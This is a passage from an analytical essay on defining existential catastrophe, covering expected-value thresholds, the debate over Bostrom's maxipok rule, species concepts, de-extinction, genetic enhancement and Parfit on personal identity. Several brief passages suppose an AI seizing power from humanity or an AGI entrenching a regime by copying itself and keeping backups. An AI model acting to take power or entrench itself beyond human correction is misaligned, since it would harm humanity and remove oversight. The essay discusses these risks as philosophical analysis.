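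V₀ − V₁ > α × (V₀ − Vₓ).

V₀ is the expected value of the future without assuming the event happens, V₁ is the expected value assuming it does, and Vₓ is the value if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90 per cent but thinks 50 per cent would also be reasonable. The table shows how much the choice of α matters at different chances of overthrowing the regime.

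| Chance of escape | Expected value after the takeover | Share lost | Existential catastrophe at 90%? | At 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 95% | Yes | Yes |
| 1% | 5.95 | 94.05% | Yes | Yes |
| 10% | 14.5 | 85.5% | No | Yes |
| 50% | 52.5 | 47.5% | No | No |

With these values, the takeover no longer meets the 90 per cent threshold once the chance of escape reaches about 5 per cent, or the 50 per cent threshold once it reaches about 47 per cent. Greaves accepts an arbitrary threshold because the concept itself is vague. This is reasonable for a definition, but less so if a government funds work only on dangers that meet the threshold.

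The classification also depends on how good humanity's prospects were before the takeover. Suppose that people already faced a 50 per cent chance of extinction, and that the regime would remove that danger. The expected value beforehand is then 50 rather than 100. The takeover reduces it by 44.05, or 88 per cent, so the same regime no longer meets the 90 per cent threshold.

If people do overthrow the regime against the odds, expected value rises from 5.95 back to 100. Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt call an improvement on this scale an "existential eucatastrophe", so Greaves can describe the history as a catastrophe followed by a eucatastrophe. A definition based on actual outcomes would imply that the takeover had never been an existential catastrophe. It would also imply that helping a stranger across the road was an existential catastrophe if the slight changes it made to who met whom and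 which children were born led, a century later, to a permanent dictatorship. Greaves finds this result a little strange, though not fatal to the definition, and it is one reason for using expectations instead.

### A lock-in that nobody knows about

Lock-in means some set of values, institutions or powers becomes effectively permanent, though the people living under it may not realise this. Greaves imagines a world dictatorship under which life is grim for almost everyone. A resistance movement forms, and people hope to bring down the regime within their lifetimes. But the dictators have powerful AI that makes their rule permanent, and only their inner circle knows this. Everyone else might reasonably go on hoping for the rest of their lives.

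Anyone who measured catastrophes by how far people's expectations fell over time would miss this one. They would also miss extinction, because it leaves nobody to expect anything. Greaves therefore asks what the expected value of the future is if we suppose that an event happens, whether or not anyone notices it.

She has to specify what kind of supposition she means, because different kinds give different results when people discover the truth. Suppose they had put the chance of lock-in at 20 per cent. On the values above, they expected a future worth 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 100 = 81. When they learn that the regime is permanent, the expected value falls to 5, a loss of about 94 per cent. If an event's badness depends on what it is evidence for, the discovery is itself an existential catastrophe, even though it did nothing to strengthen the regime.

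Greaves prefers to ask what the event would cause. On this method, which philosophers call counterfactual imaging, discovering the lock-in doesn't make it any more likely, so the expected value stays at 81. The catastrophe is the takeover, not the discovery that reveals it. She grants that someone could accept the other answer without misdirecting resources, so the choice matters more for describing catastrophes than for preventing them.

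### Vast suffering that ends

An event can cause a large loss of expected value without having lasting effects. Greaves describes a powerful sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, all of whom live in constant torture. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 life returns to normal. The victims outnumber all the people expected to live after 2200. If their suffering is worth −100 and that future is worth 100, the total is 0, the same as for immediate extinction.

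The sadist's century is therefore an existential catastrophe on a definition that uses expected value alone. Greaves suggests that one could exclude it by requiring the loss to be permanent, so that at every later date the value still to come is much lower than it would have been. The sadist's century would not meet this requirement, because from 2200 onwards the future is as good as it would have been otherwise. Her reason for the restriction is practical, since the dangers people actually worry about all involve lasting losses and a narrower definition keeps attention on them.

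That is a good reason to leave the case out of a working definition, but it doesn't make the case less bad, since the victims suffer just as much even if other people later live well. Bostrom's requirement that a loss be permanent also excludes the case, so his class of existential catastrophes can't be a complete list of the worst things that could happen.

### If extinction is not very bad

Greaves rejects extinction as a necessary condition of catastrophe but keeps its value in the formula as Vₓ. The gap between Vₓ and the value of the expected future determines how much humanity has to lose. Adding 1,000 to every value leaves that gap unchanged, so nobody has to assume that extinction is worth exactly zero.

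If the gap is small, the formula counts too many events as existential catastrophes. Suppose that extinction would be a loss of only 1 on the scale used above. Any event that caused a loss of more than 0.9 would then qualify, including quite ordinary disasters.

The formula gives absurd results if the future is bad on balance. If the expected future is worth −10 and extinction 0, the gap is −10, and 90 per cent of it is −9. An event that improves the future from −10 to −5 is a "loss" of −5, which is greater than −9, so the formula classes the improvement as an existential catastrophe.

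People who don't think extinction is terrible need some other benchmark, as Greaves accepts, but they may well still want the concept of catastrophe. Torres thinks the empty world after extinction doesn't make the outcome worse, but someone with that view can regard a permanent tyranny as a catastrophe because of everyone who would suffer under it. They could also consider it far worse than a painless extinction, which makes extinction an odd benchmark for it.

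### The losses below the line

Even people who agree on the benchmark may object to having a threshold. Suppose a decision permanently makes the future 5 per cent worse. On Greaves's definition with a 90 per cent threshold, this falls far short of an existential catastrophe. But if people make forty-five such decisions, each of which removes 5 per cent of the value that is left, less than a tenth of the original value remains, even though no single decision was an existential catastrophe.

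In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue that people who care about the long-term future should stop concentrating only on existential catastrophe. They agree that such a catastrophe need not involve extinction. For example, an AI that took power from people might conserve *Homo sapiens* much as people conserve giant pandas, in a future of almost no value. They argue against a rule that Bostrom calls maxipok, under which people acting for the good of humanity as a whole should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

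In one hypothetical example, small terrorist groups have biological weapons that could kill everyone. The world's governments can form a strong world government, which would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making civilisation 5 per cent worse at all future times.

MacAskill and Assadi divide the effect of an action into two parts:

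change in expected value = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀).

P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it. The subscript 0 marks the values without the action, and 1 marks the values with it. If survival without a world government is worth 100, the change is

(1 − 0.99) × 100 + 1 × (95 − 100) = +1 − 5 = −4.

Expected value falls from 99 to 95. Maxipok recommends the world government because it considers only P, and so it recommends the worse option.

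A world government that reduces the future's value by 5 per cent is worth having if it removes an extinction risk of more than 5 per cent. If it could remove all the risk of extinction by 2100, which is doubtful, it would be worth forming on the 6 per cent estimate from the experts in the forecasting tournament, but not on the superforecasters' estimate of 1 per cent.

The example also depends on the loss lasting as long as humanity does. If the authoritarian control disappeared after affecting only a tenth of the future's value, the loss would be 0.5 instead of 5, and the world government would be a net gain of 0.5.

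### Are futures either nearly worthless or nearly perfect?

Maxipok would be a safe guide if middling futures were very rare. MacAskill and Assadi call this claim Dichotomy. It holds that almost all possible futures have either close to no value or very high value, and that nothing we do can give the future a value in between. They quote Bostrom's remark that the concept of existential risk is most useful when the likely scenarios fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. They consider three arguments for Dichotomy.

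One argument is that good civilisations tend to get better. A civilisation good enough to achieve 1 per cent of the possible value might go on to achieve 90 per cent, much as an object that comes close enough to a planet is pulled in while one further away escapes. Growing wealth could help, because people's selfish wants are mostly limited. Someone with vast resources and even a weak wish to do good might spend nearly everything on doing good.

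MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. Some selfish desires, such as the wish to be the richest person alive, also have no limit when many people share them. And people who spend their wealth on ideals may have the wrong ones. For example, they might use most of the resources of space to build temples to a god they favour.

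A second argument is that value has an upper limit which is fairly easy to approach. MacAskill and Assadi describe a utopia of a hundred billion free and happy people, with very little suffering and a restored natural world. Hardly anyone would give up this future for a 0.1 per cent chance of an even better one and a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction. The intuition is strong, but it doesn't show that the utopia is close to the limit. Someone who goes by expected value will refuse the gamble unless the better future is more than a thousand times as good, so they can refuse it and still think a future hundreds of times better is possible.

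If there is a low limit on how good a future can be, the happy billion years on Earth might be close to the best possible future, rather than one part in 10^16 of it. But MacAskill and Assadi doubt that suffering has a matching limit. A hell with ten times as many victims seems to be about ten times as bad. Bad futures could then differ enormously in how bad they are, and making a terrible one somewhat less terrible might be the best thing anybody could do. With about 10^22 star systems within reach, a universe devoted to suffering might be more than 10^22 times as bad as the utopia is good. Even a minute chance of it would then make survival worse than extinction in expectation, which is an unwelcome result for defenders of maxipok.

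The third argument is that the best use of resources may be vastly better than almost any other. MacAskill and Assadi use "valorium" for whatever produces the most value from a given amount of matter and energy. If valorium is thousands of times better than the alternatives, a civilisation that doesn't produce it will achieve almost nothing by comparison, however pleasant it seems to the people living in it.

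The evidence from human experience is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next. But sensations of light, sound and weight grow much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and pleasure may behave the same way. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic, but they reject the argument that almost all likely uses of matter must be worthless because almost all possible uses are. Most possible arrangements of matter aren't working cars either, yet we expect General Motors to make working cars.

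They then argue that even if the best use of resources were enormously better than any other, this wouldn't establish Dichotomy, because different groups could share the resources. If a third of the galaxy goes to people who produce valorium and the rest goes to people who don't, the future is about a third as valuable as it could have been. The fraction could also be larger or smaller, and people today might be able to influence it. This is their best argument, but it works better with a few groups than with many. If thousands of independent groups divide up space, their differences may largely average out, leaving a total that is hard to change. The priority might then be to survive until the division happens.

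MacAskill and Assadi also appeal to uncertainty. Someone who is unsure whether Dichotomy is true will give substantial probability to futures of middling value. A defender could answer that if Dichotomy is true, the best futures are so much better that this possibility should dominate the calculation. But the same reasoning would give still more weight to a view on which the best futures are a million times better again, and so on without end. They think this is a reason to distrust it.

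### Whether anything short of extinction lasts

Someone might defend maxipok by claiming that only existential catastrophes affect the distant future, since empires and ideologies fade but extinction is permanent. MacAskill and Assadi point out that this claim would support a different rule. If dictatorships always fade too, the criterion would again be final extinction, meaning the end of the civilisation that humans began. That criterion would exclude permanent tyranny, as well as an AI takeover that killed every human but carried civilisation on, even though Ord ranks work on AI as the highest priority.

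Critics of the extinction criterion think it fails because lock-in, in which a society's institutions or values become fixed for a very long time, is at least as likely this century as extinction. One possible cause of lock-in is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. Unlike a human guardian of a constitution, who grows old and changes their mind, an AGI might enforce the same constitution indefinitely, because it could copy itself exactly, keep backups in many places and compare its present goals with the original ones.

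Space settlement is another possible cause. The distances between stars may make a star system much easier to defend than to attack, so whoever settles it first can keep it. Events long before either cause could also matter. For example, a dictator who seizes power for ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and might obtain AGI before the twenty years are up.

This is a good answer to anyone who argues from past empires, since no past ruler had such tools, but it is weaker as evidence that the tools would work. A machine that enforced a constitution for a million years would keep learning about the world, and might come to interpret its instructions differently. The claim that lock-in is at least as likely as extinction is a judgement about untried technology. The world-government example, which assumes a 5 per cent loss at all future times, depends on a similar claim being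 true.

### Replies on behalf of maxipok

Bostrom called maxipok "at best" a rule of thumb, and one wrong answer doesn't refute a rule of thumb. Its critics need to show that people would do better by following something else. MacAskill and Assadi instead examine a stronger claim, that in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action whose overall effect is near the best available must also be near the best at reducing existential risk. This claim has a precedent in Bostrom's earlier statement that for a certain kind of utilitarian, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

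Defenders of maxipok also need only claim that most lock-ins that make the future worse make it drastically worse, not that every future is nearly worthless or nearly perfect. A world government able to suppress dissent for ever might well destroy more than 90 per cent of the future's value, rather than 5 per cent. It would then be an existential catastrophe in its own right, and people following maxipok would reject it. Nobody has good evidence about how often lasting harms are small.

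Another reply is that an aim most people can share, such as preventing extinction, may achieve more in practice than a better aim they fight over. Rival governments might agree not to do things that would kill everyone, because each can see what it would lose. They are much less likely to agree on which values or institutions should become permanent.

A reader commenting on *Against Maxipok*, the research organisation Forethought's summary of the paper, thinks the main problem with the rule is that we don't know how to follow it. Some people would slow AI development to reduce the danger, while others would press on, hoping to make AI safe before less scrupulous developers build a dangerous version. This difficulty is serious for maxipok but at least as serious for the alternative, because someone who can't tell whether a policy raises or lowers the chance of extinction is unlikely to know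 whether it will make the next million years slightly better.

MacAskill and Assadi propose working instead on "grand challenges", which they define as events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent. This definition still sets a threshold, though one 900 times lower than 90 per cent, and it covers improvements as well as losses. Much of their practical advice is about keeping decisions open. For example, they suggest making major treaties lapse unless governments renew them, and temporarily banning claims to resources in space.

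Bostrom gives similar advice for a different reason. He thinks we may be badly confused about what is valuable, and imagines a reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wants. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, they might unknowingly choose a dismally flawed future. He concludes that we should preserve our ability to recognise what is valuable and to change course. Extinction destroys that ability completely, a dictatorship with a 1 per cent chance of escape destroys most of it, and a treaty that comes up for renewal every twenty years leaves it largely intact.

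## Where a species begins and ends

Anyone who counts survivors has to know which beings to count. That is easy today, because *Homo sapiens* has no living relatives close enough to be confused with it. It would be harder if humans changed, split into separate populations or came back from frozen cells, since biologists don't agree on what makes a group of organisms a species. They have offered more than twenty definitions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Species*.

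Under the biological species concept, the best-known definition, a species is a group of organisms that can breed with one another and produce fertile offspring. Horses and donkeys can mate, but their mules are nearly always sterile, so the two belong to different species. Phylogenetic concepts define a species by ancestry, as a group with its own line of descent. The ecological concept defines a species by the niche its members share, which includes what they eat, where they live and what eats them.

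These definitions usually pick out the same animals, but they can give different dates for the end of a species. In a hypothetical case, a flightless bird lives on one island, and in 1900 farmers clear the forest where it feeds. The survivors live on grain from a feeding station. By 1950 they have interbred with a related bird brought by settlers until none of them has only native ancestors. In 2000 a disease kills the mixed flock. The ecological concept, strictly applied, puts the end at 1900, when the last bird stopped living in the old way. Someone who goes by interbreeding might choose 1950, when the native birds stopped being a separate breeding group, or might say that the two birds were always one species. Someone who goes by ancestry could choose 2000, when the last descendant died.

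The word "extinct" is ambiguous. The philosophy blog Extinct illustrates this with the thylacine, a marsupial predator from Tasmania. The thylacine was functionally extinct by 1935 at the latest, because it could no longer reproduce, and demographically extinct when the last known animal died in a Hobart zoo in 1936. It will be "substantially" extinct only when the information needed to make another one has disappeared, and museums still hold thylacine DNA. *On the Death of Species* proposes instead that a species is extinct when the chance of any observer encountering it approaches zero. This definition works well for thylacines, but applying it to humans requires a nonhuman observer.

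### Species as individuals

In the 1970s the biologist Michael Ghiselin and the philosopher David Hull argued that a species is a single thing with a history rather than a kind of thing. Gold is a kind, because any atom with 79 protons is gold, wherever and whenever it exists. Ghiselin compared a species to a firm. People belong to a firm because of their connection to it, even if they have little in common with their colleagues.

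Hull argues that natural selection can make a rare trait common only if parents pass it on to their offspring, so the generations must be causally connected. Whatever evolves this way must therefore be continuous in space and time, as a single organism is. On this view, if another pigeon species on Mauritius evolved into a bird exactly like the dodo, the new bird would not be a dodo, and nobody needs reason, language or a conscience to be human. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, being part of the human lineage is biologically both necessary and sufficient for being human.

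The philosopher Michael Devitt objects that descent doesn't explain enough. If a foal is a zebra because its parents were zebras, we can ask why its parents were zebras, and then ask the same about their parents. Devitt thinks the answer has to include something inside the animals, such as whatever gives zebras their stripes. The usual reply is that inner features don't match the boundaries between species, since some zebras lack the mechanism that produces stripes and some cats have it.

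Whether extinction is permanent depends partly on what makes an animal a member of its species. If resemblance is enough, a good enough copy of a dodo would be a dodo. If descent is required, the copy would also need the right connection to the birds that died out in the seventeenth century.

### Change with no first generation

Descent alone can't define a species, however. *A Conceptualist View in the Metaphysics of Species* points out that if every descendant of a species' members belonged to that species, no new species could arise. We would belong to the same species as our fish ancestors. A definition based on descent therefore also needs a criterion for when a new species begins, such as when a group stops breeding with the rest or a new trait appears.

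Neither kind of break gives a clear date if a population changes slowly without splitting. If humans last another million years and a generation takes 25 years, there will be 40,000 more generations. Each generation could have children with the one before it, yet the last might be unable to have children with the first. Some living animals show the same pattern in space. *Ensatina* salamanders live in a ring around California's Central Valley. Neighbouring populations interbreed around most of the ring, but the two forms that meet at its southern end mostly don't.

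Palaeontologists who find a continuous series of fossils sometimes divide it into named species by convention. On the Ghiselin–Hull view, the whole series may be a single species. Teaching slides from UC San Diego explain that a species can change its traits without becoming a new species, and that a new species arises by breaking away from an old one. If so, phyletic extinction, in which one named species in a series is replaced by the next, is only a change of name.

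The German entomologist Willi Hennig used the rule that an ancestral species ends whenever it splits in two. By this rule, *Homo sapiens* would end when settlers on another planet became a separate species, even if nobody on Earth had changed or died. The rule helps biologists draw family trees, but an extinction of this kind would be a poor reason to declare a catastrophe.

A gradual change can still be large. Nobody can name the day a child becomes an adult, but adults differ from children. If our descendants slowly lost the ability to reason, the loss would be as great as in Finneron-Burns's case of the virus, whether or not taxonomists classed them as a new species. Someone who worries about slow change would do better to decide which human abilities they would be sorry to lose, and watch for decline in those.

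### Were the Neanderthals absorbed?

Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia until about 40,000 years ago. Their line had separated from ours roughly half a million years earlier, but the two populations later interbred, and most people outside Africa have about 1 to 2 per cent Neanderthal DNA. In 2024 Leonardo Iasi and colleagues compared the genomes of 59 ancient and 275 present-day people and concluded that most of this DNA came from one long period of interbreeding, between about 50,500 and 43,500 years ago.

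Genes also passed the other way. Liming Li, Joshua Akey and colleagues estimated in 2024 that 2.5 to 3.7 per cent of the Neanderthal genome came from modern humans, through earlier encounters. Allowing for this lowered their estimate of the Neanderthal breeding population from about 3,400 to about 2,400. Akey prefers not to call the Neanderthals' disappearance extinction, because he thinks modern humans largely absorbed them. A mathematical model published in 2025 by Andrea Amadei and colleagues shows that such absorption is possible. In the model, repeated arrivals of small groups of modern humans replace almost all Neanderthal genes within 10,000 to 30,000 years.

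If modern humans had absorbed all the Neanderthals, and everyone had had the same number of children, more Neanderthal DNA should survive today. For example, if 2,400 breeding Neanderthals had joined 7,600 breeding newcomers, the DNA of the mixed population would have been 24 per cent Neanderthal. Natural selection later removed some Neanderthal DNA, and migration diluted it, so the share was once higher than it is now. Kelley Harris and Rasmus Nielsen suggested in 2016 that it may have started at around 10 per cent. That is still well below 24 per cent, though the figure of 7,600 newcomers is only an illustration.

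The genomes of late Neanderthals are also evidence against a complete merger. In 2018 Mateja Hajdinjak and colleagues published the genomes of five who lived between 39,000 and 47,000 years ago, and found no sign of recent modern human ancestors. Mixed couples may have raised their children among modern humans, in which case some Neanderthals joined the newcomers while the groups they left died out.

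It seems most accurate to say that the Neanderthals went extinct but left some descendants. A few per cent of another group's DNA doesn't make a population a continuation of that group. For example, Odenbaugh notes in *Philosophy and ethics of de-extinction* that brown bears on some Alaskan islands have polar bear mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, but are still brown bears.

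Under the biological species concept, if Neanderthals and modern humans could have fertile children together, they were one species and no species went extinct. But a population with distinct anatomy, and presumably its own languages and customs, still disappeared. The fragments of Neanderthal DNA in different living people together cover at least a fifth of the Neanderthal genome, but nobody could learn from them what Neanderthals knew.

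### Twenty edits to a wolf

In April 2025 the American company Colossal Biosciences announced that it had brought back the dire wolf, a large predator that disappeared from the Americas more than 10,000 years ago. Its scientists recovered DNA from a tooth about 13,000 years old and a skull about 72,000 years old. They then made 20 edits to 14 genes in cells from grey wolf blood, chosen to affect traits such as size, build and coat. Fifteen of the edits copied dire wolf variants. The other five used variants already known in dogs or wolves, partly because some of the dire wolf's genes for a pale coat might have made a grey wolf deaf or blind. The team put the edited nuclei into dog eggs, and dogs gave birth to three pups.

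Colossal described the genomes of dire wolves and grey wolves as about 99.5 per cent identical. The remaining half a per cent of a genome of roughly 2.4 billion letters is about 12 million letters, so the fifteen copied variants are a tiny part of the difference. Within two weeks, the canid specialists of the International Union for Conservation of Nature replied that the pups were neither dire wolves nor suitable substitutes for them. Beth Shapiro, Colossal's chief scientist, first defended the name by saying that animals which look like dire wolves are dire wolves, but later told *New Scientist* that the pups were grey wolves with 20 edits.

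Odenbaugh distinguishes resurrecting a species, which brings back the very species that disappeared, from recreating it, which produces very similar organisms. He quotes an earlier article in which Shapiro wrote that most such projects aim only at "functional equivalents" that could fill the lost animal's place in nature. The wolves have not met even that aim, because they live in a fenced reserve and most of the large animals that dire wolves hunted are extinct.

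Resurrection may still be possible in other cases. The argument against it is that a species, on the Ghiselin–Hull view, is a chain of causally connected generations, and a laboratory animal born thousands of years after the last natural one would seem to be outside the chain. Odenbaugh replies that a baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation is human even though people assisted its conception, and that cloning a mammoth from preserved cells would connect the generations in a similar way. This reply is persuasive for a clone, because nearly all its genes would come from a mammoth, but much less so for the wolves, whose genes come almost entirely from grey wolves.

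Siipi and Finkelman (2017) conclude in *The extinction and de-extinction of species* that what someone believes about species limits what they can believe about de-extinction, and vice versa. The claim that de-extinction literally reverses extinction fits definitions of species based on overall resemblance. Someone who thinks extinction is final can instead say that the new animals are copies belonging to another species. The table shows how different tests would classify the three cases.

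| Test | A million years of slow change | Neanderthals | The wolves of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interbreeding | No clear date for an end | Part of our species, so no species ended | Grey wolves, as far as anyone can test |
| Ancestry | No end unless the line splits | A separate line that died out about 40,000 years ago, leaving some descendants | Grey wolves |
| Ecological role | An end if the way of life changes enough | Ended about 40,000 years ago, if their niche differed from ours | Not dire wolves |
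| Resemblance | An end at a date chosen by convention | Ended about 40,000 years ago | Dire wolves only if a few visible traits are enough |

### What ends besides the members

Suppose the last two frogs of a rare species die on the same day as two common frogs. Perhaps the rare frogs lose no more than the common ones, but most people would still think that something worse happened to the rare species. The environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston tried to explain why.

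Rolston argued that a species is a living process that keeps a form of life going by replacing the individuals that die. An ordinary death is part of that process, but extinction stops it and so prevents every later birth. Rolston called this "superkilling". The biologists Michael Soulé and Bruce Wilcox made the same point in 1980 when they wrote that "death is one thing; an end to birth is something else". Rolston considered extinctions caused by humans especially bad, because natural ones usually make room for new species.

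Extinction ends more than the lives of a species' last members, but it isn't obvious why that is bad. A species can't suffer or want anything. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1974 that only individuals with interests can have rights, so a species has no right to exist. He argued instead that we owe it to future people to protect endangered species. In 1973, Richard Sylvan had described a case that this duty can't cover. The last person on Earth destroys every other living thing, painlessly if possible. Sylvan thought this would be wrong, even though no future human would miss any of them. Many people agree, but they might be concerned about the individual animals and plants rather than their species.

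In *Why Do Species Matter?* (1981), Lilly-Marlene Russow doubted that people value species as such. She argued that people who say they value the tiger value individual tigers, largely for their beauty, and want the species to continue so that there will be more animals like these. This explains why people care more about tigers than about obscure beetles, and why hardly anyone regretted the eradication of smallpox. But it also suggests that a convincing imitation of the tiger would be just as good. Rolston could reply that the imitation wouldn't restart the process that had ended.

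The philosopher Christopher Preston gave a different account in 2021, using the whitebark pine of western North America. Disease and beetles have killed huge numbers of these trees, but many are still alive. Preston worries about the change in their relations with other species, such as the birds that spread their seeds and the bears that eat them. He describes it as "not a loss of life, but a loss of arrangement". This kind of loss can begin long before the last tree dies, so counting the survivors will not reveal it.

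All three accounts can apply to humans. Rolston's argument is close to Scheffler's concern for the chain of generations, though Rolston also applies it to frogs. On an account like Russow's, humanity matters because of the people in it. Preston's idea seems to fit humans even better than pines, because so much of human life depends on arrangements that genes don't carry.

Odenbaugh describes how scientists grew fertile plants from fruit tissue that had been frozen in Siberia for 30,000 years. He thinks a species with living tissue in the permafrost isn't extinct. If everyone died and a machine later raised children from frozen embryos, the biological line would be unbroken in the same sense. Rolston's process would have continued, and the world would again contain people for Russow to value. But if the machine taught the children nothing of the past, they would inherit no language, and nobody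 would remember the people who had died. A plant grown from old tissue loses much less, because plants have no traditions to pass on.

### Could enhancement create a new species?

Rueda (2022), in *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity*, describes how people might also end the human species by trying to improve it. Gene editing can already delete, replace or insert genes, and changes to eggs, sperm or early embryos pass to later generations. Parents might start by choosing edits for health or intelligence, and later add genes for physical abilities found in other animals. After many generations, the genomes of enhanced and unenhanced people might differ so much that couples from the two groups couldn't have viable children. Rueda would consider the enhanced people a new species because of this barrier to reproduction and the difference in genomes. He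 expects the process to take a very long time.

The barrier to interbreeding could also be social. The philosopher Nicholas Agar has argued that radical enhancement would probably take people out of the human species. If enhanced people had very different interests and habits from everyone else, the two groups might rarely have children together, even if they were biologically able to.

Interbreeding may become a poor test of species once people can edit embryos. A laboratory able to make the changes that stopped two groups from interbreeding might also be able to make an embryo from both. If half the couples who wanted a child together could have one only with a technician's help, it would be unclear whether there were one or two species. Enhanced people might also differ by degrees, like the salamanders, with every group able to have children with the groups most like it.

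Even if a new species arose, *Homo sapiens* would not necessarily be extinct. Rueda thinks many people would refuse enhancement, so the two species would probably coexist. The human lineage would then have split, and terminal extinction would come only if the unenhanced later died out, had no more children or all chose enhancement for their descendants.

People who support enhancement for its benefits but don't want a new species could say that the new species would be an unintended side effect, and that the benefits justify the risk. Rueda considers this answer awkward for anyone who cares about the distant future, since the side effect is foreseeable. He rejects the idea of a duty to create a better successor, partly because earlier generations would bear the burden of pursuing a benefit that might never arrive. But he admits that even moderate enhancements might add up to a new species,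 and he leaves that problem unsolved.

### A treaty to preserve the species

*Protecting the Endangered Human*, by the legal scholars Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002), proposed a treaty to prevent such changes. The draft "Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species" grew out of a conference at Boston University in 2001. Countries that joined would have to prohibit anyone from starting a pregnancy with a cloned embryo, or with embryos, eggs or sperm containing a deliberate heritable change. They could not opt out of particular clauses. Annas, Andrews and Isasi also wanted both acts to become international crimes.

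Annas and colleagues argued that no scientist or company has the right to redesign humans without the consent of everyone affected, and that only a body representing the whole world could give that consent. They also thought the procedures were too dangerous for the resulting children. Their most distinctive argument was that creating a new species could lead to genocide. The new species would probably see ordinary humans as inferior and fit for slavery or slaughter, and ordinary humans might kill the newcomers first out of fear. They accepted that cloning might save humanity if a catastrophe made everyone sterile, but foresaw no such need.

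Several critics doubted that a ban would work or was needed. According to Annas and colleagues, the biophysicist Gregory Stock thought nobody could enforce a treaty, because any country that broke it could capture a profitable market. The biologist Lee Silver also expected parents and markets to make the technology unstoppable, and predicted a division between the "GenRich" and the "naturals". The science writer Colin Tudge hoped most people would reject it without being forced to.

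International agreement has been hard to reach even on cloning alone. In November 2003 a United Nations committee voted 80 to 79 to suspend talks on a French and German proposal for a cloning treaty, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* (2003). Europe already had a narrower agreement, the Oviedo Convention of 1997, which forbids interventions that aim to change the genes of a person's descendants but binds only the countries that have ratified it. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, though the girls were plainly members of *Homo sapiens*.

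The proposed ban also covers far more than changes that could produce a new species. *Heritable human genome editing* gives the example of replacing a defective gene in sperm so that a child doesn't inherit spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling muscles. The child would have a version of the gene that most people have, so the edit would bring the child closer to the rest of the species. A supporter of the treaty could answer that a complete ban is easier to enforce than one with exceptions, and that the danger to the child is reason enough. These are reasonable grounds for caution about editing embryos, but they don't depend on preserving a species.

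Bostrom criticised the genocide argument in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005). He expected enhanced people to differ from one another by degrees and overlap with the unenhanced, not form two camps. He added that the tallest 90 per cent of people could already join together to kill or enslave the shortest tenth, but that well-organised societies prevent this. The danger may still be serious, since people have often enslaved or massacred others over much slighter differences. But those crimes happened within one species, so keeping everyone in it wouldn't remove the danger.

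The draft treaty's preamble derives human dignity and rights from "our common humanity". If that means belonging to *Homo sapiens*, a child whose genes placed her outside the species would have no claim to human rights, even if she could think and suffer. Annas and colleagues feared that others would deny such children their rights, but basing rights on species membership would make that easier to defend. If rights depend instead on what someone can feel, understand or choose, the child has them whatever her species, and so does a human who can't have children with anyone.

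Someone's species is evidence of their ancestry, and often of whom they could have children with. It is also a good practical guide to loss while humans remain much as they are, but a much poorer one once a population changes or splits. Parents might lose nothing they cared about if their great-grandchildren belonged to a new species. A people could also lose a great deal without any change of species, if their children all survived but grew up without their language or any memory of them.

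## When persons cannot be counted or told apart

Death tolls and population thresholds depend on the assumption that each person is a single individual who is either alive or dead. Biologists can count frogs on the same assumption, even when they disagree about where a species ends. The assumption is safe for nearly everyone now alive, but philosophers have described people for whom it would fail, and engineers may one day build minds for which it does.

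### One person becomes two

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines that he is one of three identical triplets. An accident fatally injures his body and the brains of both his brothers. Surgeons divide his brain and transplant one half into each brother's body. Two people wake up, and each believes he is Parfit, seems to remember his life and has his character.

If each half of a man's brain is transplanted into a different body, he has either died, become one of the two resulting people, or become both. It is hard to believe that he died. People have survived with half their brain destroyed, so a single successful transplant would have saved him, and Parfit asks, "How could a double success be a failure?" The two halves are exactly alike, so nothing could make him one of the two people rather than the other. If he is both, the two might lose touch, meet years later as strangers and play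 tennis, and we would have to say that one man was playing against himself.

Parfit concludes that the question is empty. Once we know that there will be two people, each with half his brain and all his memories, we know everything there is to know. He compares the case to the split of the French Socialist Party in 1881. A historian could describe exactly what happened without deciding whether the party had ceased to exist or continued as one of the two new parties.

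If we must choose a description, Parfit thinks the best one is that neither resulting person is him. But he doesn't think division is anything like dying, because his relation to each of them contains everything that ordinary survival contains. To treat division as death, he writes, is "to confuse two with zero". Someone who dreaded it would be like someone who refused a drug that doubled their years of life, except that the extra years from division are lived at the same time.

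Parfit (1993) later argued that identity can't be what matters in survival, because nobody can be identical with two different people, yet what matters can hold between one person and two. In his view, what matters is psychological continuity, the links of memory, intention and character that join a person to their own past and future. He adds that any cause of these links will do, though others who agree with most of his argument require a normal or a reliable cause. This disagreement is unimportant for surgery, but it determines whether copying a mind onto a computer preserves what matters.

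The philosopher David Lewis counted differently. As Parfit explains in a reply to him, on Lewis's account there were two people all along, who shared a single life until the operation, as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. Lewis can therefore keep the belief that identity matters. The drawback is that the number of people in a room today may depend on what surgeons do next year.

Nobody is likely to perform this operation, because the lower brain probably can't be divided without damage. Parfit thought this obstacle was merely technical, because the part that sounds impossible, dividing one person's consciousness, had already been done. *Divided Minds and the Nature of Persons* (Parfit, 1987) describes tests on patients whose hemispheres surgeons had disconnected. Psychologists could show such a patient a different question in each half of the visual field and get a different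 answer from each hand. Philosophers still disagree about whether these patients have two minds or one that is imperfectly unified.

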